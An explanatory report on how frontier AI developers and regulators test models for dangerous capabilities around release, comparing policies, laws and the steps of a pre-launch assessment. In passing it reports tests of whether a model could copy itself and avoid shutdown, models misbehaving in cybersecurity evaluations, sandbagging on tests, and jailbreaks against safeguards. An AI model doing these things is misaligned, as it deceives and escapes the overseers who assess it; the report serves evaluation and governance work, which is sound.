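# Testing frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities only before release

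## What release-gated testing is and why it became the default

Release-gated testing means running the full set of dangerous capability tests on an AI model only when its developer is about to release it. Most developers of the strongest models work this way. They test intensively in the days and weeks before a launch, publish the results with the model, and don't run the full set again until the next launch.

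The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so a model can leave the frontier without changing. The same document defined dangerous capabilities as abilities to cause significant harm, through deliberate misuse or by accident.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests a model for one such ability. It may be a set of biology questions that software marks, or a trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. A full assessment combines all these evaluations with expert judgement and a written decision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members build frontier models, makes the same distinction between structured tests and the analysis used to draw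 conclusions about risk from their results. The Forum estimates that developers can compare a new model with an older one on automated benchmarks within days, while a deeper assessment of a model near a threshold of concern takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the early results look worrying. Trials with human novices are so expensive that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model.

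A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one moment in its training. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. It is called a "system" card because it usually also covers what surrounds the model, such as usage rules and monitoring for abuse.

### One model from training to update

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, are two configurations of a single model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first pretrained the model on text from the public web, other datasets, and material that other models had generated. It then post-trained the model to be an assistant with the behavior it wanted. Along the way, it saved checkpoints, which it calls snapshots.

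Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 before the public could. In examples from the system card, an engineer used it to add a setting to two coding tools, and someone else had it translate the prompts of a safety evaluation. The company also used reports from this pilot period as evidence about the model's behavior.

Release-gated testing happens between the end of training and the launch. Unless Anthropic noted otherwise, every evaluation result in the system card came from the final snapshots. Outside groups also tested the model, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own. Anthropic then judged, for instance, that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but had not crossed its threshold for novel ones, though it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Based on such judgements, Anthropic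 released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards. It released Mythos 5, which has the same weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), to a small group of trusted partners with some of those safeguards lifted.

After launch, Anthropic suspended access to both configurations on June 12 to comply with US export controls and restored it on July 1, according to a notice to the model that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. Anthropic later released version 5.1 of both, with a new system card that reported the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. The evidence about risk had also changed between the two launches. In the new card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". It did so because it had become less certain after recent disclosures of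 incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, not because of a higher test score, as it had already explained in a periodic Risk Report in August.

### How the practice began

The practice took shape with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022. That month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to test it for problems ranging from false statements to help with chemical weapons. Months of testing and adjustment followed, and OpenAI ran adversarial tests on the launch version on March 10, 2023.

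One of the outside groups was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, gather resources and avoid shutdown, and found the versions it examined ineffective at this. But ARC did not have access to the final version, which could take in more text at once and in some cases solved problems better. Weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need further experiments on the deployed model.

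Next, in July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would carry out internal and external security testing of their systems before release. Fist and colleagues (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, noted that an accompanying document limited the promise to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. Eight more companies joined in September. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), independent experts would do part of the testing, and biosecurity and cybersecurity were among the main concerns.

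In October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety, the UK government suggested a broader set of practices. Developers would evaluate a model's predecessors before training began, then evaluate the model itself at checkpoints during training, extensively before deployment, and at regular intervals afterwards. The government still considered outside evaluation especially important before deployment, because the findings could inform irreversible decisions.

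Companies were meanwhile writing their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the first to September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by December 2025 twelve companies had done so. Few of these policies limit testing to releases, and several mention checks during training, but release is the most common fixed point for testing. Google DeepMind, for example, assesses the risks of each new frontier model for its first external deployment, and of later versions only if they bring meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

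Lawmakers have since tied requirements to release as well. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to complete a full risk assessment at least before they place a model on the market, and to run lighter tests throughout its life. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for voluntary government access to a model for up to 30 days before its developer releases it to other trusted partners. The White House announced in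 August that the resulting framework was final but did not publish it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

### The case for testing at release

The main argument for testing before release is that release opens the model to anyone, including people who want to do harm and have little money or skill, when previously only the developer's staff and a few partners could use it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that misuse by such people usually becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available, so developers can address it close to release. Much of the worry about biological weapons is that a model will give step-by-step help to a novice who could not have managed alone. Testing before launch prevents this if the developer holds the model back when the results are bad.

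Some launches are also impossible to undo. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 three days after launch. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and train the model further, and the company cannot recall the copies. For such a model, the assessment before publication is the last one that can change the outcome. Even with a hosted model, withdrawal works best against harms that build up gradually and does little about a sudden, severe one.

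A developer with two weeks of expert time also has good reason to use it on the version that customers will get. A model in the middle of training may not follow instructions well enough to show what it can do, and the Forum warns that a benchmark run on an early-stage model may be uninformative before fine-tuning. OpenAI's experts struggled to draw relevant behavior out of GPT-4's base model, which had only learned to predict text, so the company concentrated on versions with further training. Earlier results may also fail to carry over to the finished product, as happened with ARC's.

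Testing before release is also easier to organize inside a company. A launch has a date, so the testing team can book experts and computing time. It has a fixed product, so everyone knows which checkpoint the results describe. Somebody has to approve it, so the team knows whom to report to and can influence the decision. If the results are bad, the obvious remedy is to delay the launch. Research models have no launch date, fixed product or release decision. A company may train a great many of them, most never become products, and fully assessing each one would take more expert time than any developer has.

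Regulators like to tie duties to release for similar reasons. An official can see that a company has released a model and check whether the required report came with it, but cannot see a checkpoint finish training in a data center. A duty attached to release is therefore easy to define and comparatively easy to enforce. Many governments are also likely to want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety testing before they allow its deployment, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

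These are good reasons, especially for models with published weights and for misuse by people with few resources. The Forum acknowledges that they are weaker for some other dangers. A model that can act autonomously or deceive its testers may be a risk even in controlled settings, and a model that a sophisticated adversary would want is a risk as soon as its weights exist, because they could be stolen.

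### The comparison with consumer products

Testing before sale is normal in other industries. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for parts a child could choke on, and put medical devices through clinical trials. In each case the main danger is to the person who buys or uses the product. A car that has not left the factory does not injure drivers, so it makes sense to test it just before sale.

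METR discussed this comparison in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It accepted that a framework centered on testing before deployment would suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption. But it objected that a powerful model can also endanger the public while still inside the company, through theft of the weights, misuse by employees, or the model's own behavior. For these risks, METR preferred a comparison with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where strict security starts long before deployment.

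METR called testing before release likely necessary, though insufficient alone, and wrote that companies should not stop doing it. Its argument, sometimes misread as a case against such testing, was for more attention to neglected work, including earlier tests and better forecasts of what the next model will be able to do. METR has also kept evaluating individual models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 that September, both in partnership with the developer, alongside a newer proposal for assessing the risk from AI development inside companies.

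The comparison with cars also fails because a car changes little in the months after its crash test, whereas in that time a model's developer may retrain it or users may find better ways to get results from it. METR did not stress this difference.

Testing only before launches leaves three gaps: models may be used internally before launch, the time between releases varies, and minor versions come out often. Internal use can begin well before the full assessment is complete, and METR argued that companies should at least test for dangerous capabilities before that use becomes widespread.

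The time between releases depends on commercial plans, so full assessments can come close together or far apart. METR's list includes reports covering OpenAI models from January, February, April, August and November 2025, and then none until June 2026. The intervals between reports ranged from about four weeks to about seven months, but they only approximate the gaps between launches because METR does not evaluate every model.

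Minor versions are difficult to test because there are so many of them. Even in 2023, GPT-4 gained a version with vision in September and a successor, GPT-4 Turbo, in November, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). A developer that fully assessed every update would be testing almost constantly, but to skip an assessment, it needs evidence that the new version is no more capable than a model it has already tested.

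## Deciding which events require testing

A developer should list in writing, ahead of time, the events that will require a test. Otherwise the staff who want to ship a change will decide, usually under a deadline, whether it is big enough to need testing. A written list also lets regulators and other outsiders hold the developer to its commitments.

An event may require a full assessment, a quick automated check, or only a published report. Company policies and the European Union's code of practice deal mostly with testing, and the state laws in California and New York mostly with publication, so the same event can require quite different work under different rules.

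### What changes at each event

All the rules discussed here cover a public launch.

A limited preview gives the model to a chosen group of outsiders first. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work with its Astra model to a small group of testers before widening access (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A company can reduce misuse by vetting a small group, but vetting does less to prevent harmful actions that the model takes without being asked. A preview can also grow until it is effectively a launch, so the list should specify when it counts as one.

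A company may first release a model through a single product, such as a chat application, where it controls the tools and the filters. Later offering the same model to programmers, who can attach their own tools, is a separate event, and so is building a new product on a model already in use. OpenAI (2026) built such a product in September with dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, and added an appendix about them to the model's existing system card. An agent that runs all day has more chances to do damage than the same model answering questions.

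Publishing a model's weights requires separate testing, even if customers have been using the model for months, because outsiders can then retrain it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers should therefore try further training themselves if the company plans to release the weights. Tests for a hosted launch may not have included further training.

New tools and more computing can make a model more capable without further training. A model that could only write code may be able to attack a network once it can also run commands, and many models solve harder problems with more computing for each answer. A test result therefore holds only for the tools and computing the testers used. Getting a model's best performance in a test is called elicitation, and OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation effort as a lower bound on what people will get from the model in real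 use.

Further training changes the model itself, and it can be anything from a small adjustment of tone to a long run that teaches new skills. It causes most of the difficulty in writing a rule, because a rule that covered every training run would require testing far too often.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind define the trigger

OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which OpenAI expects the risk of severe harm to rise meaningfully, and a safeguards report sets out the protections against that risk. OpenAI gives four examples of what it covers:

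- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally;
- any agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only its own staff use;
- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding major features, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply;
- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

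Before deploying a covered model, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert testers, laboratory studies and outside evaluators. Only the automated tests are guaranteed, even though the deep dive comes closest to a full assessment.

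The wording leaves out some updates. Suppose OpenAI already treats a model as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of its two thresholds, and has safeguards in place. An update that makes the model better at hacking, but has no plausible chance of reaching the upper threshold, "Critical", could fall outside the rule unless it counts as a new frontier model. There is a good reason to leave out such updates, since the safeguards were already designed for a dangerous model, but those safeguards may have been adequate only for the weaker version.

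A company can find an unexpected rise in capability from an incremental update only by measuring it, so somebody has to run at least a quick test on updates that the rule doesn't yet cover. OpenAI's framework has no fixed procedure for that test. If it is unclear whether the rule covers an update, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

OpenAI can also assess a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI determined on August 7 that its model Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, and then extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. It confirmed the judgement on September 1, before release. At that level, its framework requires safeguards during development, whatever the release plans. If OpenAI had waited until launch to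 test Astra, it would have learned of the model's capabilities too late to protect its own research systems.

In August OpenAI also said it would revise the framework to bring training and deployment together. In November *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards for research, internal use and external release, but the April 2025 version remains the latest published framework.

Google DeepMind has a more explicit procedure for updates. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company carries out a "critical capability assessment" before a new model's first external deployment. A later version needs another assessment only if its capability or performance has risen meaningfully and Google believes the rise could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

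To decide whether a new version needs testing, Google runs a smaller check on various checkpoints when it completes a round of post-training. It looks at where the version came from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. It may add short, automated forms of its dangerous capability tests. Google compares the new version with the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment. This is sensible because if each version were compared only with the one before it, ten small improvements could each pass and add up to a large one that nobody had assessed.

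The framework also defines a "new" model. Google counts versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come primarily from the same foundational training run, even if their names or numbers differ.

As an exception, Google may skip the assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as a preview for a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The framework does not identify this function. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI welcomed the clearer account of how Google reassesses new versions but criticized the thin governance section for not specifying who is responsible for which decisions and who can block a deployment. OpenAI does name the group that decides unclear cases.

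Google's assessment rules do not separately require testing when a model gets new tools or more computing, or when its weights are published. Instead, its testers try to anticipate the tools and computing that people are likely to use with the model. If people go beyond what the testers anticipated, Google would have to notice this through its monitoring after release.

### California and New York

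California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for an updated frontier model only if it is a "substantially modified version", as the law firm Goodwin quotes the act in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act addresses testing separately, by requiring a developer's written framework to cover the assessment of catastrophic risk as part of deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, according to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm.

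New York's RAISE Act has almost the same trigger. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so a developer that launches a model in December 2026 has no duty under it yet. From January, developers will have to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

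New York largely leaves developers to decide how much change is substantial, and their frameworks must address when a model is modified enough to require disclosures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Lawmakers have a reasonable case for this. Any figure they wrote into the law, such as a percentage of extra training, would soon be out of date, and small amounts of training can sometimes matter more than large ones. But this lets a company set the threshold wherever it likes. Google has in effect set its own, since it uses its two conditions to determine whether it has made "a substantial modification".

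It is also unclear whether the phrase covers changes such as giving an existing model new tools or ten times the computing power for each answer. These changes do not obviously modify the model itself, but they may make it far more dangerous. A cautious developer would include them in its own definition.

### The EU code's two levels

The European code has the most detailed triggers. Signing it is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act, although following the code is not conclusive evidence. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

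*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the two levels of testing in Measure 1.2: lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, and a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. The lighter tests can be automated and need not meet the code's full standards for evaluations. The company can define the trigger points by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, or the computing and other means available to the model. Under Measure 1.1, signatories must list their trigger points in their safety frameworks and justify their choices.

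For the full assessment, the company identifies the severe risks the model could create, analyzes each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and goes through the steps again. It does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Worrying findings from the lighter tests, monitoring or serious incidents can also lead to a full assessment at any other time.

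The company documents the result in a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report includes the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires an updated report, with a new full assessment behind it, when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. The code's examples are:

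- a condition that the company itself listed in advance has come about;
- further post-training, additional tools or more computing has materially changed what the model can do or tends to do, or will do so;
- people are using the model in materially different ways, or developers are building it into different systems;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- better evaluation methods or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

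An incident or a better test can therefore require a company to reassess a model that has not changed. The other rules compared here are less explicit about this.

If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish both the assessment and the updated report before making the change available on the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem, and the code does not specify a number of days. Once the company has approved an updated report, it has five business days to give it to the AI Office. A company acting in good faith may delay a report by up to 15 business days if it supplies an interim one, so the full report can arrive after the launch, though the assessment must still be finished beforehand.

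Measure 7.6 also requires a company to provide an updated report at least every six months on any model that is among its most capable on the market. Under Measure 1.2, this six-month rule also triggers a full assessment. The company is exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, if the company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. The six-month rule matters most for a company that keeps improving a leading model without replacing it.

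OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, describes how the company follows these measures, but its wording is looser than the code's. Signatories of the code undertake to run lighter tests at suitable trigger points. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" do so, at points that may include the release of an updated model. The code's six-month exception requires that the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, while OpenAI's version requires only that its capabilities have not "materially" changed. Giving the model a new tool could therefore rule out the exception under the code but not under OpenAI's wording. However, OpenAI's document is a public summary, and the full framework that it must give the AI Office may be stricter.

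### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

A dispute in spring 2025 showed why the definition of a release matters. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25 and opened it to free users of its Gemini app within days. It did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until mid-April.

TechCrunch asked about the missing card in early April. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, replied that the company considered the release experimental, meant to gather feedback before a full launch, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She said Google had already done safety testing. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit.

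By Google's account, it had done the testing and only the report was late. But for about three weeks, the public could use the model and could not see the test results. The label indicated how finished the product was, but did not change what a malicious user could do with it.

Google's framework was at version 2.0 that spring. Under the current version, the label would not excuse Google from testing, because Google DeepMind defines low-risk external deployments as small, private releases to particular groups or organizations, and a model that anyone can use for free is neither. The framework's disclosure section still sets no deadline for a public report, so a delay like the one in 2025 would not breach it. California's law is stricter here because it requires the report by the time of deployment, even if the company has not yet declared the product finished.

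### Matching events to rules

The Gemini case suggests defining each event by something that staff can observe. "Before anyone outside the company can use the model, except testers who have signed an agreement" leaves much less room for argument than "before a significant release." Terms such as "material" and "substantial" are hard to avoid for further training, but a company can run a quick test after every completed training run and use the result to decide whether to test further. Each entry should also name the person who rules on doubtful cases.

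In the table, "full" means a full assessment, "light" a quick or automated check, and "report" a published transparency report. New York's requirements begin in January 2027.

| Event | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | California and New York | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public launch of a new frontier model | Automated tests; deep dive if the advisory group asks | Full | Report | Full, before the launch |
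| Limited preview of a new model | As for a public launch | Full, unless Google accepts it as low-risk | Report, if the preview counts as deployment | Full, if the preview places the model on the market; otherwise light at chosen trigger points |
| First release through one product only | As for a public launch | Full | Report | Full, before the release |
| New product built on a released model | Covered if existing reports no longer apply | No separate trigger | Unclear | Full, if the new use materially undermines the earlier reasons |
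| Publication of a released model's weights | Covered if existing reports no longer apply | No separate trigger | Unclear if the model is unchanged | Full, if publication materially undermines the earlier reasons |
| New tools or more computing at use | Covered if the change is significant and existing reports no longer apply | No separate trigger; tests try to anticipate it | Unclear | Light at chosen trigger points; full if the earlier reasons no longer hold |
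| Further training | Covered if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly | Light after post-training; full if both conditions hold | Report, if the modification is substantial | Light at chosen trigger points; full before release if the earlier reasons no longer hold |
| Six months since the last report | No fixed interval | No fixed interval | Not a trigger for this report | Full for the most capable models, with three exceptions |

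## Running the full assessment before a launch

A full assessment begins when a developer chooses the checkpoint to test and ends when someone with authority approves, delays or cancels the launch. In between, testers prepare a copy of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, run automated tests and slower tests with human experts, and try to get the model's best performance. They compare the results with thresholds, test the safeguards and write a report. Some of these steps overlap, and testers may have to return to an earlier one after a bad result.

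Most frontier developers have separate teams for building and testing a model, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The testers still rely on the builders, who supply the checkpoint and know a lot about how to get strong results from it.

### Preparing the model

Testers want a checkpoint as close as possible to the one customers will get, but they also want it weeks before launch because expert tests are slow. Training often continues until shortly before launch, so they may have to run the slow tests on an earlier checkpoint and save the quick ones for the final version.

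They also need a copy of the model that rarely refuses requests. A finished assistant refuses many questions about pathogens or computer attacks, so a low score may show only that the model declined to answer. A user could get past the refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards) or by retraining the model after obtaining its weights. The Forum calls the test copy a "low-refusal" model, and Anthropic calls it "helpful-only". The Forum notes that developers may also train this copy further in the dangerous subject.

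Removing refusals doesn't always work completely. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September 2026 launch, the helpful-only copy still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Testers should check for such refusals before the experts arrive, since finding them afterwards could mean repeating the sessions.

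### Automated tests and expert tests

Automated tests usually come first because they are inexpensive to run and show where the experts should concentrate. To assess risks from known biological weapons, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 long virology tasks, virology questions with images, and a test of whether it could design DNA fragments that evade gene synthesis companies' screening. An unexpectedly low score deserves as much investigation as a high one, because the test setup may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

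Expert tests take longer because people have to run them. In what the Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, testers check the model for a particular ability that an attacker would need and probably lack, such as laboratory skill. If the model can't supply it, the attacker still can't proceed. This reasoning can fail if the experts picked the wrong obstacle or if an attacker combines two models that each lack something different. A threat simulation avoids some of these assumptions. Participants, some with the model and some without, work through a large part of a realistic scenario using harmless substitutes. But a reassuring result may only mean that the trial had too few participants to detect an effect.

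Specialists in biology and chemistry worked with Mythos 5.1 on attack scenarios and rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, while a third rated it 0, so a company with time to consult only one of them could have reached either conclusion.

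Anthropic also ran a planning exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. The task was harmless but tested whether generalists with a model could replace rare specialists. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Five teams are too few to measure the difference well, though the result suggests that the model closed much of the gap.

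### Getting the model's best performance

Testers continue elicitation throughout the tests by varying the prompts, adding tools, allowing more computing for each answer and sometimes training the model further. Anthropic's red teamers, who tried to get harmful help from Mythos 5.1, generally had access to extended reasoning, web search and research tools.

When the model fails a task, the testers have to work out why. If the cause is a bad prompt or a broken tool, they should make the easy fix and try again. A skilled attacker could sometimes overcome other kinds of failure too. A failure is good evidence that the model lacks the ability only if it persists through serious attempts to overcome it.

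Testers can always try another prompt, so they need some basis for stopping. The Forum advises matching the effort a realistic attacker would make, given the attacker's resources and alternatives. A novice might copy a jailbreak from the internet, whereas a well-funded group might retrain stolen weights. Users find better techniques after a launch, so the Forum suggests leaving a buffer below the threshold or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

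Elicitation is easy to cut when time is short, because it has no obvious end point and stopping early tends to make the model look safer.

### Comparing the results with thresholds

A developer should set its thresholds before seeing any results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places this work in the planning stage, before any analysis. Some AI developers also write down their methods, scoring rules and statistical plans in advance, which makes it harder to change the thresholds after a bad result. The Forum warns that testers often discover a flaw in a test only while running it, so a rigid plan can commit them to a mistake. Testers who change the plan can keep most of its benefit by recording the date and reason for each change.

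Anthropic considered a score above 0.80 on the long virology tasks notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. It scored 0.58 on the image questions, where human experts averaged 0.22. It did much worse on the DNA test, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic doubts that this test reliably predicts whether the designs would work.

Anthropic concluded from these and other results that the model might be able to help a novice with known weapons, and it applied the corresponding safeguards without establishing whether the model could. This can avoid weeks of argument. It works only if the company already has adequate safeguards for the higher level, and it makes testing those safeguards more important.

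For novel weapons, Anthropic did determine that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, because the model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and often made errors that only an expert would catch. The company still restricted access to advanced biology help.

Some tests can't establish whether a model is dangerous. In a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only copy scored within the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to show differences between strong models and its targets were simulated people.

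### Testing before and after safeguards

Most of these tests measure what a model could do if its safeguards, such as refusals and filters, failed. Testers also need to attack the finished product to find out whether those safeguards work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should run and report both kinds of test.

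To show why, they tested four models from 2024 on chemistry questions related to weapons but mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. For illustration, they set limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
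| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge, but GPT-4o was far more willing to help. The Claude and Gemini models refused about as often as o1, but o1 would be more useful to anyone who got past its safeguards or stole its weights. A company would have had to measure both knowledge and refusals to see both differences.

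Bowen and colleagues presented their exercise as a demonstration because they chose their limits arbitrarily and had no access to versions without safeguards. Compliance with a fixed set of requests is also a limited measure of safety, because a persistent attacker will rephrase a request that fails. Testers of a real product must therefore also try jailbreaks. Anthropic had its own staff and outside groups test the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 in its public configuration, and reported no evidence of a jailbreak in its most serious category.

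Capability tests need to come before safeguard tests because capability results determine how strong the safeguards must be. Red teamers can't finish attacking the filters until engineers have finished building them. If the red teamers get through, the engineers need time to repair the filters, and the red teamers need time to attack the repaired version.

Safeguards can also change after the tests. On June 11, 2026, two days after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic amended the system card because it had changed a safeguard for frontier language model development. According to a mirror of the amended card, Anthropic's *claude fable 5*, the new safeguard falls back to an Opus model. Tests of the original safeguard would be weak evidence of how well its replacement works.

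### Writing up and deciding

The assessment team writes a report on what it tested, how hard it tried to elicit dangerous abilities, what it found and how sure it is. Some developers also ask separate reviewers to challenge the methods and conclusions, which is most useful when the results are unclear.

The Forum recommends that the people who decide on the launch not be the ones who ran the tests, so that project pressures don't fall directly on the testers. The decision-makers need the authority to stop the launch and formal responsibility for the risk that remains. If several teams share that responsibility loosely, each may assume that another has raised the alarm.

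When early results suggest minimal risk, some developers begin a limited release while in-house tests continue. They give the model to trusted partners or limit how much each person can use it.

### When the model changes during testing

If experts test an earlier checkpoint, their results describe a version that nobody will release. To get around this, some developers have explored running the slow tests on a nearby checkpoint, then using automated measurements to check that later training has not changed the model too much. In April 2025 the Forum considered this method not yet reliable and noted that developers made conservative allowances for later changes.

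Mythos 5.1 is a recent example. Anthropic used different copies for different tests:

- Participants in the expert red teaming and the planning exercise generally used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint.
- Several scores on the automated tests for known weapons came from the same kind of earlier copy, because refusals would have distorted the results.
- The automated tests for novel weapons used the final version.

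According to a summary elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic ran all these evaluations on the final checkpoint. The detailed account contradicts this and is more likely to be right, because it explains why the testers needed another copy.

Anthropic relied mainly on judgement to apply the earlier copy's results to the released model. It described the earlier copy as representative, and it based its final decision on the release candidate and the trend across several checkpoints. In its account of the expert tests, Anthropic gives no measurement of how much the model changed afterwards. The earlier copy had both received less training than the released model and not been trained to refuse requests.

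Those differences affect the conclusion about novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold partly because it was overconfident and made scientific errors. But Anthropic acknowledged that such flaws might be more pronounced in the helpful-only copy. If so, the experts may have seen a weaker assistant than someone would get by bypassing the released model's safeguards. Anthropic could have reduced this doubt by making a helpful-only copy of the final checkpoint and repeating at least the automated tests on it.

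Reading transcripts from several checkpoints can also help. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of such a check on an earlier model. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts of dangerous capability tests from two partly trained checkpoints, the final checkpoint, and a helpful-only checkpoint. It used another Claude model to flag signs of refusal or deliberate failure, and researchers read the flagged transcripts and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic also examined by hand the cases where scores had fallen sharply between checkpoints, because a fall can mean that the model has learned to refuse rather than lost an ability.

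A developer can limit the problem by setting a date after which any further training requires repeating the automated tests. If the scores then rise noticeably, the experts test the model again and the developer postpones the launch.

### A schedule worked back from the launch date

Suppose a company that runs its models on its own servers plans to launch one on Monday, March 15, 2027. The model is close to a capability threshold. The experts are already under contract, and the tests have worked on earlier models. The times for automated and expert tests follow the Forum's estimates, and the other times are illustrative. The schedule treats every weekday as a working day, including public holidays.

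| Step, latest first | Who does it | Six-week schedule | Two-week schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | Product team | March 15 | March 15 |
| Reserve for problems | Everyone | March 11–12 | None |
| Decision | Designated executives | March 10 | March 12 |
| Report and review | Assessment team and internal reviewers | March 4–9 | March 11 |
| Safeguard tests | Red teamers and safeguard engineers | February 25–March 3 | March 9–10 |
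| Automated tests repeated on the final checkpoint | Assessment team | February 25–March 3 | None |
| Comparison with thresholds and follow-up | Assessment team and subject experts | February 22–24 | Part of the report |
| Expert tests and elicitation | Inside and outside experts | February 8–19 | March 4–8 |
| Automated tests | Assessment team | February 3–5 | March 2–3 |
| Choice of checkpoint and low-refusal copy | Assessment and post-training teams | February 1–2 | March 1 |

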